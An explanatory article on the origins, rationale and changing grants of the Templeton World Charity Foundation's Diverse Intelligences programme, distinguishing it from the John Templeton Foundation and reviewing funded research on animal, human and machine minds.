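# Origins and Rationale of the Templeton Foundations' Diverse Intelligences Priority

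## Which Templeton foundation funds Diverse Intelligences

Diverse Intelligences (DI) is a funding priority for research on the many forms of intelligence in animals, humans and machines. The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF), a charity in Nassau, the Bahamas, launched it in 2016. People often mistakenly credit the John Templeton Foundation (JTF), a separate and better-known grantmaker near Philadelphia. The mistake has become easier to make since 2026, when JTF opened its own programme on intelligence, worth more than $60 million.

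Neuroscientists, philosophers, biologists, computer scientists and anthropologists all study intelligence, but according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Diverse Intelligences*, they rarely have the chance to work together. TWCF therefore wanted DI to build a new scientific community as well as fund research. It did not hold that community to one definition of intelligence. The foundation's *Templeton Emerging Scholars Fellowship in Diverse Intelligences* (2025), a call for nominations of assistant professors, counts the coexistence of several schools of thought among the initiative's strengths and covers "human, non human, machine, or cosmic" intelligence. A project under that call might ask how to recognise intelligence in an organism radically unlike a human being, how genes and environment together produce cognition, what culture and technology add to human thinking, or what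 fundamental differences remain between people and computer systems.

### Three charities, one founder

Sir John Templeton (1912–2008) grew up in Winchester, Tennessee, and made his fortune as an investor. According to the *Capabilities Report*, a history for the 25th anniversary of the John Templeton Foundation (JTF) in 2012, he borrowed money in 1939 to buy 100 shares in each of 104 companies, and sold his investment business for $440 million in 1992. He spent much of his wealth encouraging people to study spiritual questions with the methods of science. He thought most religions had lost interest in new ideas, and hoped this research could make them as progressive as medicine or astronomy. He wrote into JTF's governing documents the idea that humans know less than 1 per cent of spiritual reality.

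Three charities carry on this work. According to the Gifford Archives' *About Us*, Sir John chartered the Templeton Religion Trust, also headquartered in the Bahamas, in 1984. JTF followed in 1987, with a staff of three working above his son Jack's garage in Bryn Mawr, Pennsylvania. TWCF came last, in 1996, according to its *Transforming lives across the world*.

In the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Interview with Heather Templeton Dill & Jennifer Templeton Simpson*, Dill, Sir John's granddaughter and JTF's president at the time, explained why there are three charities. Her grandfather had advocated diversification as an investor and applied it to his giving, so he varied the charities' governance, location, size and legal jurisdiction. "But they all have the same mission," she said, and all three treat what the family calls Science and the Big Questions as their central funding area.

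The founder's wishes tie the charities together more closely than is usual in philanthropy. Sir John left long governing documents because he had watched other American foundations drift from their founders' intentions. Dill remembered the motto of Sir John's son Jack as "Not mine, not ours, his." After Sir John died, Jack, who then ran JTF, began to require a statement of donor intent for every proposal the foundation funded.

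Some people also have ties to both foundations. Dill led JTF from 2015 to 2025 and is now one of the twelve trustees listed in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Our Team*. Her husband, the sociologist Jeffrey Dill, chairs that board. Two other trustees, the biologist Jeffrey Schloss and the astrophysicist Nidhal Guessoum, sat on JTF's board in 2012, and another, the psychologist Robert Emmons, once ran a JTF-funded project on gratitude. Below the boards, the foundations also have formal "Members". The John Templeton Foundation's *John H. Templeton, Esq* describes a family lawyer who is a Member of both JTF and TWCF and also advises the Templeton Religion Trust.

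With this much overlap, the charities could easily have picked up ideas from one another, but they still make their own decisions. TWCF has its own president and a staff of 22, and it runs its own competitions. JTF had no formal part in awarding the 2025 DI fellowships. TWCF's programme staff worked on the proposals with the candidates, outside experts reviewed them, and TWCF's trustees made the final decision.

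The two charities in the Bahamas, the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) and the Templeton Religion Trust, are less clearly separate. *TWCF Appoints Francis Campbell as President* (2026) announced that Campbell would lead both from the last quarter of the year. They share at least one other employee, a systems specialist who appears on TWCF's staff list and in the Templeton Religion Trust's *About Us*. Credit for DI, though, depends on the distinction between the Nassau charities and the Philadelphia foundation, which is fairly clear.

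Both organisations have helped to confuse outsiders. In its anniversary history, JTF repeatedly calls itself "the Templeton Foundation", as if there were only one. TWCF publishes its announcements under the byline "By Templeton Staff". When a scientist thanks "Templeton" for a DI grant, readers can't tell which charity paid, and most will assume it was the one they have heard of. Both charities also call their main subjects "priorities", and the largest funding area at each has "Big Questions" in its name.

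### The twelve priorities JTF announced in 2019

The best single check on the attribution is a JTF announcement of 12 March 2019, when DI was already in its third year at TWCF. JTF committed about $325 million from 2019 through 2023 to twelve Strategic Priorities, and DI is not among them (John Templeton Foundation, 2019). Five concern religion: Religious Cognition, Science-Engaged Theology, Dynamics of Religious Change, Programs in Islam, and Health, Religion, & Spirituality. Science of Purpose, Intellectual Humility, and Science of Character Virtue concern character and how people live. Mathematics & Physical Sciences and Cultural Evolution are fields of research. The remaining two are Public Engagement and Programs in Latin America.

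DI does not appear there under any name. Intellectual Humility is about how people hold their beliefs, despite its similar name. Religious Cognition and Cultural Evolution touch on how minds work, but neither title suggests a programme on the variety of minds across species and machines.

JTF could also have included DI on its list. Kimon Sargeant, JTF's vice president of programs, explained that some of the twelve subjects continued major earlier investments and others were new directions, so a programme that JTF had begun in 2016 would have qualified as a continuation. Heather Templeton Dill, the president who announced the list, was involved in all three charities and almost certainly knew about DI. The most likely explanation is that JTF saw no need to list a subject its sister charity was already funding, though JTF gave no reason for leaving any subject out.

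If JTF had split the $325 million evenly among its priorities, each would have received about $27 million, or $5.4 million a year. JTF did not publish the actual division, and the shares may have been very unequal. TWCF spent about $40 million on DI between 2016 and January 2025, or a little under $5 million a year. DI was therefore about as large as an average JTF priority, which may be one more reason why people mistake it for one.

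The twelve priorities were to receive 80 per cent of JTF's grantmaking in Science and the Big Questions, its largest funding area. That implies a total of roughly $406 million for the area over the five years, including about $81 million for other subjects in the area. JTF kept an Open Funding Track for good proposals outside the twelve subjects. Its other areas, including character, free markets and genetics, kept their existing priorities. A researcher who worked on animal or machine intelligence could therefore still apply to JTF in 2019, although JTF had no standing programme on the subject.

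### What JTF funded near the subject

JTF had funded research on intelligence for years, but mostly in a narrower sense. When it reorganised its grantmaking in 2010, it made "Exceptional Cognitive Talent and Genius" one of its five core funding areas. Sir John believed that society should find and nurture the next Galileo or Copernicus, and JTF's money in this field went largely to the study and schooling of very gifted children. It funded *A Nation Deceived*, a 2004 report led from the University of Iowa that argued for letting bright pupils skip grades. It supported a Vanderbilt University study that followed up, at age 50, people from a group of 2,966 whom researchers had identified in the 1970s as being in the top 1 per cent in mathematics by age 13. It also funded Robert Plomin's work at King's College London on the genetics of high cognitive ability.

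Work in the genius area compares people with one another by ability, whereas DI exists largely to study cases that don't fit on that scale, such as a bee colony or a chatbot. The genius area is better seen as related to DI than as an early version of it. TWCF's own charter also has the genius heading, and *Our Purpose* offers support for programmes that identify or nurture genius, alongside genetics and voluntary family planning.

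The two efforts also ran side by side for several years, so DI did not replace JTF's genius area. JTF was still accepting applications under that area in August 2020, four years after TWCF launched DI, according to the funding-listings website fundsforNGOs (2020). Inside Philanthropy's *John Templeton Foundation* reports that JTF later folded some of the work on genius and genetics into a newer Life Sciences area.

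One earlier JTF grant was much closer to DI. By the time of the anniversary history, JTF was funding a project on complexity at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies what brains, cities and societies have in common. The project's three parts covered the evolution of complexity and intelligence on earth, led by David Krakauer; the mathematical laws by which biological and social systems change as they grow; and the rise of complex societies. Krakauer's part treats intelligence as something that evolved and that scientists can study across living things, which would fit comfortably within DI. But it was only one part of one grant, some years before TWCF's programme began.

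There may well have been others. JTF presented the projects in its anniversary history as a sample of more than 450 active grants in 40 countries, and the John Templeton Foundation's *New Grants H1 2025* (2025) lists 84 more that became active in six months. The 2019 list therefore doesn't show that JTF spent nothing on animal, cellular or machine minds before 2026. JTF has also given $4.2 million to a team led by the University of Rochester, which is studying how living things generate and pursue their own goals, and whether AI systems might ever do the same. That project could easily have been funded by a DI grant. People who credit JTF with DI are mistaken about the programme, but JTF is interested in the subject.

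### Where DI ranks at TWCF

Diverse Intelligences (DI) has been a leading programme at the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF). The foundation groups its priorities into stages that run roughly from basic research to practical use. DI is in the first stage, Discovery, along with Accelerating Research on Consciousness, Economics and Human Flourishing, and Listening & Learning in a Polarized World. The Development stage contains Global Innovations for Character Development and The Science of Religious and Spiritual Exercises, and the Launch stage contains Forgiveness and Building the Field of Human Flourishing. TWCF also runs local programmes in the Bahamas, including a youth essay contest on the "laws of life", an idea Sir John first tried in his home county in Tennessee.

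This list shares no titles with JTF's twelve, but the subjects overlap a good deal. Both charities fund work on character and the scientific study of religion. The family evidently never reserved each subject for a single charity, so JTF could open a programme on intelligence in 2026 without breaking any rule. A DI-like topic is therefore weak evidence of who paid for a project, and the grantmaker's name on the award is much better evidence.

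In its 2025 fellowship call, TWCF described DI as its largest investment in any area of research. This is a strong claim, since TWCF's *Core Funding Areas* says the charity devotes more than 60 per cent of its resources to big questions in science and religion. However, the claim compares DI only with other areas of research. TWCF also has Development and Launch priorities, which exist partly to turn findings into practice, and it did not say whether it had spent more on any of those.

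## Why and how the priority began in 2016

Pranab Das, the physicist who directed DI from 2017 to 2022, described its origin in *What are Diverse Intelligences?*, a 2020 podcast episode from Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF). He said that TWCF hired a new president, Andrew Serazin, in 2016. Serazin assembled a team that included people already interested in the subject, and the idea for DI came out of various workshops the team held. Das said the writing of Sir John Templeton, the foundation's founder, had largely inspired it. According to Das, Templeton had asked whether the world might contain many intelligences that people had never taken the time to notice, and had more or less charged the foundation with finding out.

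The date is secure, since Templeton World Charity Foundation's *TWCF launches three global diverse intelligences hubs* also gives 2016 as the start. The rest of the account depends mostly on Das, who became director a year later, may have heard about the first workshops from colleagues, and was speaking on a podcast that TWCF supports. Still, the account is plausible, and it implies that Sir John did not plan DI himself, since he had died eight years before a new president and his staff chose the subject.

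According to Peter Jordan (2024), an Oxford scholar who studies the founder's ideas, Sir John instructed his charities to put humility in theology first, ahead of what he called his other favourite charities. Diverse Intelligences fits best under humility, though placing it there takes some interpretation. Because the charities were so closely tied to Sir John's wishes, any president with a new subject would have wanted to base it on the founder's words.

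### Sir John's writing on other minds

Das paraphrased the founder's question and named no book as its source. He seems to have been quoting from memory, since later in the interview he gave one of Sir John's sayings as "How little we know, how much to learn", whereas the usual version ends "how eager to learn". Sir John may never have published the question about intelligences in Das's words, but he did publish several ideas that lead towards it.

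The most important idea behind the priority is humility. *From Soul Science to Spiritual Information* (Jordan, 2022) traces Sir John's views on science through his books. In *The Humble Approach* (1981), Sir John argued that egotism stops people from learning because it hides how small their ideas of God, the universe and themselves may be. He wanted scientists "humble enough to admit that the unseen is vastly greater than the seen". He also believed, following the Unity School of Christianity, that the universe is an outward manifestation of God. On this view, a scientist who discovers something about nature also discovers something about God, and it would be arrogant to assume that human beings already know every kind of mind in the universe.

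Sir John sometimes came close to saying this outright. At the ceremony for the twelfth Templeton Prize winner, he said that God is "untold billions of beings on planets of millions of other stars", as well as everything that people have not seen (the speech is on the prize's website). During his lifetime, JTF took up the possibility of life beyond Earth at a 1998 symposium called Many Worlds. The physicist Paul Davies was one of the speakers (John Templeton Foundation, 1998), and he later wrote a list of research suggestions for one of Sir John's books.

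Elsewhere he put human beings firmly at the centre. In *God Reveals Himself in the Astronomical and in the Infinitesimal*, Templeton (1984) argued that the universe had been prepared for intelligent life, and gave the human brain as evidence. *The Humble Approach* treats human intelligence as a turning point, after which people could help to steer evolution as "co-creators" with God. The other minds in these passages are God's and those of beings on distant planets, so including octopuses or computers would considerably extend what he wrote.

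Das offered a second, probably stronger link. In *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute*, a Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) podcast about the summer school it funds for early-career researchers (DISI), he credited Sir John with the idea that everything builds on itself and becomes more interesting as it grows more complex. Das applied this to intelligence, which he imagined rising from the cell to the organ, the small animal, the person and the group. Sir John did express similar ideas in his writing. According to Jordan (2024), in *The Theological Significance of the History of Science*, an article that TWCF helped to fund, Sir John rejected the view of nature as a machine and preferred to see it as an organism "building itself up from within". He adopted the biochemist and theologian Arthur Peacocke's idea that nature has levels, each of which needs concepts that the levels below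 it do not supply. A research programme on how simple minds combine into complex ones follows fairly naturally from these ideas.

So Das was broadly right about the inspiration. Sir John gave his charities a reason to expect unknown minds, and Serazin's team decided to look for them in animals and machines.

### Andrew Serazin and Pranab Das

Serazin came to TWCF with experience of funding unusual ideas. According to the World Economic Forum's *Andrew Serazin*, he had led the creation of Grand Challenges Explorations at the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, a global health and development scheme that went on to fund more than 1,000 projects. That work had no obvious connection with animal minds or religion, but it gave him practice in designing ways to find researchers a foundation would otherwise miss.

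Das knew the Templeton charities much better. According to the Faraday Institute, a Cambridge centre for the study of science and religion, he earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin on Hopfield networks, which are simple mathematical models of how connected cells might store memories, and moved to Elon University in North Carolina in 1993. He also published on chaos theory and free will. Elon University reported that at one point he oversaw more than $6 million in grants across three JTF-funded initiatives.

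Two of the three initiatives were part of Global Perspectives on Science and Spirituality, a programme Das began in 2003 to support scholars in Asia and in Eastern and Central Europe. One group in Japan studied *kokoro*, a word for both heart and mind, and another in Prague worked on biosemiotics, the study of signs and meaning in living things. The third initiative assembled a library of books on science and religion and gave about 150 sets to colleges and research centres. Das ran competitions for this work, which drew more than 150 applicants and involved outside experts, peer review and visits to the winners. He told the university, "My role has been that of a judge, not an enthusiast."

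His appointment is the clearest personal link between DI and JTF's older work on science and religion. TWCF chose a director who had learned grantmaking through work that JTF funded, in a field that mattered a great deal to Sir John.

### How TWCF found its first grantees

TWCF began DI with what Das called the champions mechanism, which he credited to Serazin, rather than an open competition. The reasoning was that the foundation's staff knew little about the subject and should ask people who knew more. The staff told a couple of dozen distinguished scientists and philosophers that TWCF wanted to find people doing interesting work, and each of these champions could recommend a few possible grantees. The candidates then went through peer review, and TWCF narrowed the field to what became the first couple of batches of grantees.

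Meanwhile, the staff surveyed the relevant fields and settled on three challenges, which they used to find later grantees. Das described this as "looking under the streetlights," meaning that the team picked topics on which it thought research could make progress and accepted that it would leave a lot out.

The champions mechanism suited a subject with no society or journal of its own, because an open call would have reached only people who already saw themselves as working on it. But if two dozen champions named three people each, TWCF would have had about seventy candidates, all known to someone eminent. Peer reviewers could remove weak proposals from that list but could not add researchers whom no champion had heard of. This weakness matters more for DI than for most programmes, because DI's premise is that experts have overlooked things. TWCF evidently still liked the approach in 2025,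 when it again relied on nominations for its DI fellowships.

### The case against a single scale

Das considered the plural "intelligences" in the programme's name very important because it meant that there is no one thing called intelligence. He started from a deliberately loose definition of intelligence as apprehending the world successfully. Many researchers prefer to define it as problem solving, but Das worried that people tend to choose problems they are good at. In his view, that is how psychologists arrived at the IQ test, which rewards skill with words, numbers and shapes and has little to do with empathy.

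He then cited the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed that people have several separate intelligences, including one for movement and others for dealing with people. Das argued that if humans alone have that much variety, animals and AI must have more. His favourite example was the bonobo, an ape closely related to the chimpanzee. He said that bonobos are the only great apes that do not murder, and that they manage this through comfort and empathy. In his view, they have solved a problem that humans have not, using an ability that no IQ test would detect.

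Gardner's theory is weak support for this argument. Many intelligence researchers reject it because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, which would be surprising if the abilities were separate. But DI has good reason to avoid a single scale across species even if Gardner is wrong about humans. The correlations come from people who sat the same tests, so they can't be used to rank a honeybee against a whale. The anthropologist Erica Cartmill, who co-directs DISI, objected to the idea of "one canonical yardstick" for every mind without relying on Gardner's theory.

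### Scattered disciplines and human flourishing

The isolation that TWCF hoped to end exists within disciplines as well as between them. *The Brilliance of the Living World*, TWCF's call for research on non-human minds, points out that some biologists study crows and others study whales, but few have worked across many species. Their methods and theories differ, and some schools of thought rule out non-human intelligence from the start. Many of these research communities also have little money.

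Das wanted DI to give researchers shared theories of the kind he knew from physics, where a good theory predicts things nobody has yet studied. A theory of planning based on birds, for example, should yield a falsifiable prediction about squirrels. He hoped the theories would also keep the researchers talking to one another after TWCF's funding ended.

The complaint about isolation was fair but a little overstated. Cognitive science has brought psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists together for decades, and JTF had already funded work at the Santa Fe Institute on the evolution of intelligence. But no funder treated the whole range of minds as one subject. When asked whether other foundations were doing the same thing, Das answered "Yes and no" and said the closest comparisons were with work on the ethics of AI.

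The last stated reason was that people would benefit. TWCF exists to help people flourish, and Das argued that if scientists learned what makes certain kinds of intelligence successful, people might be able to strengthen those kinds in themselves. He cited Brian Hare and Vanessa Woods, whose book *Survival of the Friendliest* (2020) traces human success to friendliness. Hare suspects that dogs evolved from wolves, and bonobos from a chimpanzee-like ancestor, because evolution favoured the friendlier animals.

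This is the least convincing part of the rationale. Even if Hare is right, evolution changed dogs and bonobos over many generations, and a person who wants to be kinder can't copy that process. Das was more careful when the interviewer suggested that research on bees might unlock the human brain. He called "unlock" a tricky word and said only that, given the common ancestry, it would be surprising if there were no lesson. On that more modest view, DI might improve our understanding of people, and any gain in their wellbeing would come later, from someone else's work.

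The hope explains why a charity devoted to human progress would pay for research on bees. In *Introducing Templeton World*, Templeton World Charity Foundation acknowledged that people share some of their faculties with other species and might engineer others in machines, but it placed human nature "at the very center" of its work. Cartmill, by contrast, speaks of "decentering the human". The funder and some of its researchers seem to have wanted the same studies for different reasons.

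### The charge of a religious agenda

Critics have long objected that Sir John's money is used to bring religion into science. In 1999, the physicist Lawrence Krauss criticised JTF for deciding that science and religion should be more closely connected. Scientific American's obituary of Sir John reported the charge that his foundation was twisting scientific concepts in the name of religion. The biologist Jerry Coyne, the most persistent critic, told the writer Mitchell Waldrop that JTF wanted to use the prestige of science to validate religion.

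Coyne came closest to DI's subject when Jane Goodall, who studied wild chimpanzees, won the Templeton Prize. In *Jane Goodall nabs the Templeton Prize* (2021), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he praised her research and agreed that it had shown humans to be less exceptional than people once thought. He objected to the claim that her work connected humanity to a greater purpose, because he took "purpose" to be a polite word for God.

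All of these critics were writing about JTF, the Prize or Sir John's giving in general, not DI. The usual replies are also general. JTF grantees such as the psychologist John Cacioppo and the physicist Anthony Aguirre told Waldrop that they had never felt pressure to reach religion-friendly conclusions. Sir John said "what I'm financing is humility", according to JTF, and expected the foundation to stand apart from dogma and personal belief.

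DI's own documents offer some support for its critics. In its call on non-human minds, TWCF named "spiritual progress" among its goals and invited tests of whether animals feel awe or even worship. It asked whether chimpanzees that dance and shout near waterfalls might be "praising creation". It also declined to fund "mechanistic models of animal cognition". That exclusion echoes Sir John's dislike of viewing nature as a machine, and it is more troubling than the talk of worship. An animal that seems to grieve may be doing something much simpler, and a funder that won't pay for research on the simpler explanation makes grief look like a better explanation than it is. TWCF gave no reason for the exclusion, though it may have thought that such research had plenty of support elsewhere.

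However, the same call required falsifiable hypotheses, and peer reviewers helped choose the grantees. Das also told his interviewer that there is no morality outside of human beings, a view that fits poorly with the idea that he was directing a covert religious campaign. The founder's religion clearly influenced which questions TWCF asked, but there is much less reason to think that it influenced what the research found.

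### Whether plants and slime moulds are intelligent

Some biologists think the word "intelligence" should not be applied to organisms without brains. In 2007 Amedeo Alpi and 35 other plant scientists objected to the new field of "plant neurobiology". They argued that plants have no neurons, synapses or brain, and that the label added nothing to the understanding of how plants work. They were writing only about plants, nine years before DI began, but their argument extends easily to slime moulds. A slime mould is a single cell that can find the shortest path through a maze to food, and one can describe this in terms of chemistry and flowing fluid without mentioning intelligence. The botanist Anthony Trewavas replied to Alpi's group that metaphors of this kind help scientists think of new experiments.

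TWCF suggested that people might have missed the intelligence of plants, bacteria and fungi because people notice what happens over seconds or days and at roughly their own size, while these organisms live on very different scales of time and size. The foundation accepted that it is risky to see human qualities in other creatures, but thought it just as risky to deny them dogmatically. It also asked researchers to work out how far, if at all, the behaviour they observed was a sign of intelligence.

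That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't settle what would count as intelligence. Das's definition is so loose that a thermostat meets it by successfully apprehending a small part of the world. The plural "intelligences" makes this harder, because someone who says that a fungus has a different intelligence from ours still has to explain what makes both of them intelligences. Das was relying on the shared theories he hoped for to explain this, and DI's researchers were still working on those theories in 2020.

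## How its aims and grants changed from 2017 to 2026

DI's subjects changed little between 2018 and 2025, but TWCF changed how it funded them. It first funded separate projects, then tried to combine their results into general theories, and finally paid for fellowships and university centres that might outlast the programme.

### The questions and challenges of 2018

One of the earliest dated statements of DI's aims is in Templeton World Charity Foundation's grant record for the DISI pilot, which received $233,342 from April 2018. The record describes a two-week school at the University of St Andrews in Scotland, where participants would ask how people can recognise intelligences unlike their own in the living world, how they can shape human intelligences, and what they can learn from intelligences "beyond biology".

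At about the same time, TWCF wrote the three challenges that told applicants what it wanted. They are undated, but the grants help date them. *Morality in the Machine Age* existed by July 2018, because a grant that began that month quotes it word for word. *Beyond the Turing Test* refers to the seventy years since Alan Turing's 1950 paper, which suggests a date of 2020. However, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi already had a grant with the same title in December 2017, so TWCF probably revised an older text. *The Brilliance of the Living World* shares several passages with the other two and is probably about as old.

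A machine passes Turing's test if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. TWCF objected that the test measures only a machine's behavior. It wanted a theory that also compared the hardware of animals and machines and explained how each kind of intelligence relates to consciousness and emotion. Tononi was an obvious person to fund because he is known for integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, so a computer could behave exactly like a person and feel nothing. He received $899,868, more than twice the average DI grant.

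The same challenge ruled out projects that assumed human consciousness was made of "an immaterial substance". Many traditional ideas of the soul make this assumption, so the exclusion counts against the view that DI is a way to promote religion.

The Brilliance of the Living World covered animals, plants and microbes. Templeton World Charity Foundation asked for a common framework for friendship, trust and devotion in non-human groups, and for a cross-species theory of "mental time travel", the ability to recall the past and imagine the future. It did not want catalogues of new examples of known behaviours. For Morality in the Machine Age, the foundation asked for AI tools that would strengthen people's own moral judgment.

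Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) funded a good deal of work on human intelligence, although no challenge was about human intelligence in its own right. TWCF's *A World Alive with Brilliance* describes 43 Diverse Intelligences grants. By a rough count, half are about animals and other living things, a third are about people, and about half a dozen are mainly about machines. The human projects include studies of altruism in children and the strengths of employees from working-class backgrounds.

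These projects fit DI's three standing aims better than they fit the challenges. The aims, which TWCF was already using in August 2020, are to map intelligence in the natural world, to nourish human intelligence in its social, moral and spiritual forms, and to encourage practical and positive uses of AI. TWCF's website still had almost the same wording in early 2025.

### What grantees studied and found

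Erica Cartmill received a grant to look for humour in apes. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Play, Humor, and Joy in Great Apes* promised criteria for spotting joking behaviour that other researchers could apply to other social species. Human babies served as a model for this work. According to the Max Planck Society's *Do apes have humor?*, babies start to tease at about eight months, before they can speak, for instance by holding out an object and then pulling it back.

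Cartmill, Isabelle Laumer and two colleagues searched 75 hours of video for similar behaviour (Axios, *Great apes' playful teasing points to origin of humor*, 2024). The animals were 17 chimpanzees at a zoo in Leipzig and nine bonobos, four orangutans and four gorillas at San Diego Zoo, according to The Psychologist. The team identified 18 kinds of playful teasing and found teasing in all four species. The researchers concluded that the mental abilities needed for joking probably evolved at least 13 million years ago (Scimex, *'You're such an ape!' Playful teasing seen in our primate cousins*).

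This is good evidence of teasing and weaker evidence of humour. An ape that pokes a relative and waits for a reaction evidently expects one, but it may not find the result funny. The sample was small, and all the animals lived in zoos. Templeton World Charity Foundation went further in September 2025, reporting "measurable signs of joy" in great apes, dolphins and kea parrots. Researchers still have to infer joy from behaviour they can measure, such as laughter and play.

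Madeleine Beekman of the University of Sydney compared animals with plants and slime moulds, concentrating on conditioning, in which an organism learns that one event predicts another. *Brainless Intelligence*, from Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF), explains that conditioning is a good basis for comparison because scientists understand it better in animals than any other form of learning. Yet in its challenge on the living world, TWCF had said it was not interested in "work on conditioned response". The foundation seems to have applied its exclusions more loosely than it wrote them, which makes its refusal to fund mechanistic models of animal minds a little less worrying.

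The results in plants are disputed. A paper listed under *Brainless Intelligence* revisits a 2016 report that pea plants can learn to associate the breeze from a fan with light. Kasey Markel repeated that experiment with more plants and a blinded analysis, and did not find the effect. The original team replied that Markel's method differed from theirs in important ways. Researchers have had more consistent success with slime moulds. TWCF also funded a later project on learning and decisions without brains, and the papers listed in the foundation's *Turning Intelligence on Its Head* range from sponge larvae to the ultraviolet markings on flowers.

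In the human category, Sue Fletcher-Watson of the University of Edinburgh asked whether autistic people have a social intelligence of their own that standard measures miss. In 2020 her team published an experiment in which people passed a story along chains of eight. Chains of autistic people kept as much detail as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more, which suggested a mismatch between two styles of communication. But the experiment had only nine chains, and a larger study of 311 people, published in 2025, found no difference between the three kinds of chain. The later result weakens the mismatch explanation, but it also counts against the view that autistic people are simply worse at communicating.

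### Why a programme that avoided AI funded AI research

In his podcast interview (Stories of Impact, 2020), Das also said that DI had decided early on not to "dive into the world of AI", where Google, Facebook and Apple had far larger budgets than TWCF. He was answering a question about whether engineers might build something like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and added that DI didn't fund people working on questions like that. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn to solve unfamiliar problems as people do, was unlikely any time soon, because machines have fairly rigid goals while hunger, stress and hormones keep changing human ones.

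Morality in the Machine Age followed the same financial logic. Companies were already funding profitable AI, but Templeton World Charity Foundation saw little direct funding for research on how AI affected people's moral capacities. It therefore planned to find laboratories that had money for technical work and fund their research on these effects. It would not fund fully autonomous machines or technology meant to replace human moral decisions.

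Max Tegmark's grant (July 2018 to July 2020) came under the sixth task in that challenge, making AI interpretable so that people can understand a machine's seemingly moral decisions. A neural network learns from examples, and even its designers usually can't say what rule it has learned. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Intelligible Intelligence* says that Tegmark would try to turn such networks into the simplest possible ordinary computer code, which people could read or software could check. One suggested use was on the "risk scores" that help courts decide on probation.

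One result was AI Feynman, a program by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Tegmark that finds formulas in data. It recovered all 100 equations in a test set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71. Udrescu and Tegmark thanked TWCF among their funders. The program was an advance, but laws of physics are unusually simple, and a network that predicts who will reoffend may not contain any short formula.

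The other well-known AI grant went to Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong at Duke University, who received $205,147 in 2018 to study whether AI could improve people's moral judgment, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence*. Their test case was the allocation of donated kidneys. The team asked people online which facts about patients should count, varied those facts across made-up cases, and used machine learning to build an algorithm from the answers, according to Duke Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Artificial Intelligence (2020-2021)*.

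Das told his interviewer that a hospital committee might make its own decision and then ask the AI what the wider community would have chosen. The two would usually agree. If they disagreed in, say, one case out of ten, the committee would work out whether the AI, the public or the committee itself was mistaken.

That is a sensible use, though the grant description is too confident in saying that computers can avoid "ignorance, confusion, and partiality". An algorithm trained on people's judgments can also learn their prejudices, as Das pointed out in the same interview. Duke Bass Connections lists among the team's publications a 2022 survey of the British public on which patients should get ventilators first. A committee can learn what people think from surveys like this, but it won't necessarily decide better as a result. DI also paid for *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a Templeton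 World Charity Foundation project in which the philosopher Seth Lazar asks whether people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them.

These grants therefore fit Das's remark fairly well. DI funded work on how people understand and use AI rather than joining the race to make it more capable. In at least one exception, TWCF described Ryota Kanai's DI project, on whether consciousness could emerge in machines, as research on AGI. Grantees could also have aims of their own. DI's challenge was about probation tools and everyday decisions, but Max Tegmark was evidently thinking well beyond those. In the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark*, he says that he would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove that it was beneficial.

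### From separate projects to shared theories

By August 2020 DI had made about 75 grants, and Das said it was moving on to "synthesis". TWCF had just completed a round of synthesis grants, which combined work from different fields, and was planning another round for "frameworks". Das hoped these would be shared, testable theories, each explaining how a set of intelligences relate to one another and how one might evolve into another.

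DISI was the main way of bringing the necessary people together. After the pilot, TWCF gave it $2,660,958 for December 2018 to November 2021. TWCF's *Building a Community of Practice in Diverse Intelligences* describes a month-long school each summer for 40 academics and five "storytellers", who would present DI's themes in creative work. Participants would start joint projects across disciplines, and existing grantees would hold a summit during the school. The grant also paid for synthesis prizes and a study of how the new field was developing, including the effects of TWCF's funding.

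The John Templeton Foundation (JTF) lists a project on its website for an annual three-week DISI at St Andrews, with grants for the best participant projects and events to attract new funders. So JTF seems to be helping to pay for the summer school that TWCF started, which adds to the confusion over credit.

DI's grantmaking slowed after 2020. By January 2025 TWCF had made just over 100 grants worth about $40 million, so roughly three quarters of them date from the first four years or so. The turn to synthesis probably explains some of this, since it relied on people TWCF had already funded. During these years TWCF also pursued a five-year strategy centred on human flourishing and character, and this emphasis extended to DI. At a 2022 workshop in Silicon Valley, experts drafted scenarios for the future of AI and human intelligence that focused on flourishing. TWCF's *The Future of Intelligence*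 presents this work as a counterweight to dystopian thinking. The workshop had the same name as JTF's 2026 programme but was a separate project.

### The four themes of the 2025 fellowship

In January 2025 TWCF invited nominations for its DI fellowships. Three of the four themes closely follow the questions from the DISI pilot seven years earlier:

| Subject | DISI pilot, 2018 | Standing aims, by 2020 | Fellowship themes, 2025 |
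| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living world | Recognise intelligences different from our own | Map intelligence in the natural world | Recognizing Intelligences |
| People | Shape human intelligences | Nourish social, moral and spiritual intelligence | Shaping Human Intelligences |
| Machines | Explore intelligences beyond biology | Encourage practical and positive uses of AI | Intelligence Beyond Biology |
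| Genes | None | None | Whence Intelligence |

The fourth theme, on how genes and development give rise to intelligence and character, was the only clear addition. Genetics was already in TWCF's charter, so the theme connected DI with another of the founder's interests.

The word "cosmic" was also new, but DI had already shown interest in the subject by funding Laurance Doyle of the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, to study humpback whales. Whales call to one another across great distances, and a listener has little information besides the sound. Das thought decoding their calls would be good practice for decoding a message from space.

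The 2025 fellowship call from Templeton World Charity Foundation invited projects on the moral obligations that arise as AI develops, which could mean obligations to people as well as to machines. Beyond the Turing Test had already asked whether it could ever be wrong to damage a machine or turn it off. Morality in the Machine Age excluded work on the moral status of machines unless it was part of a broader study. The 2025 call had no such exclusion, so researchers had more freedom to study the question.

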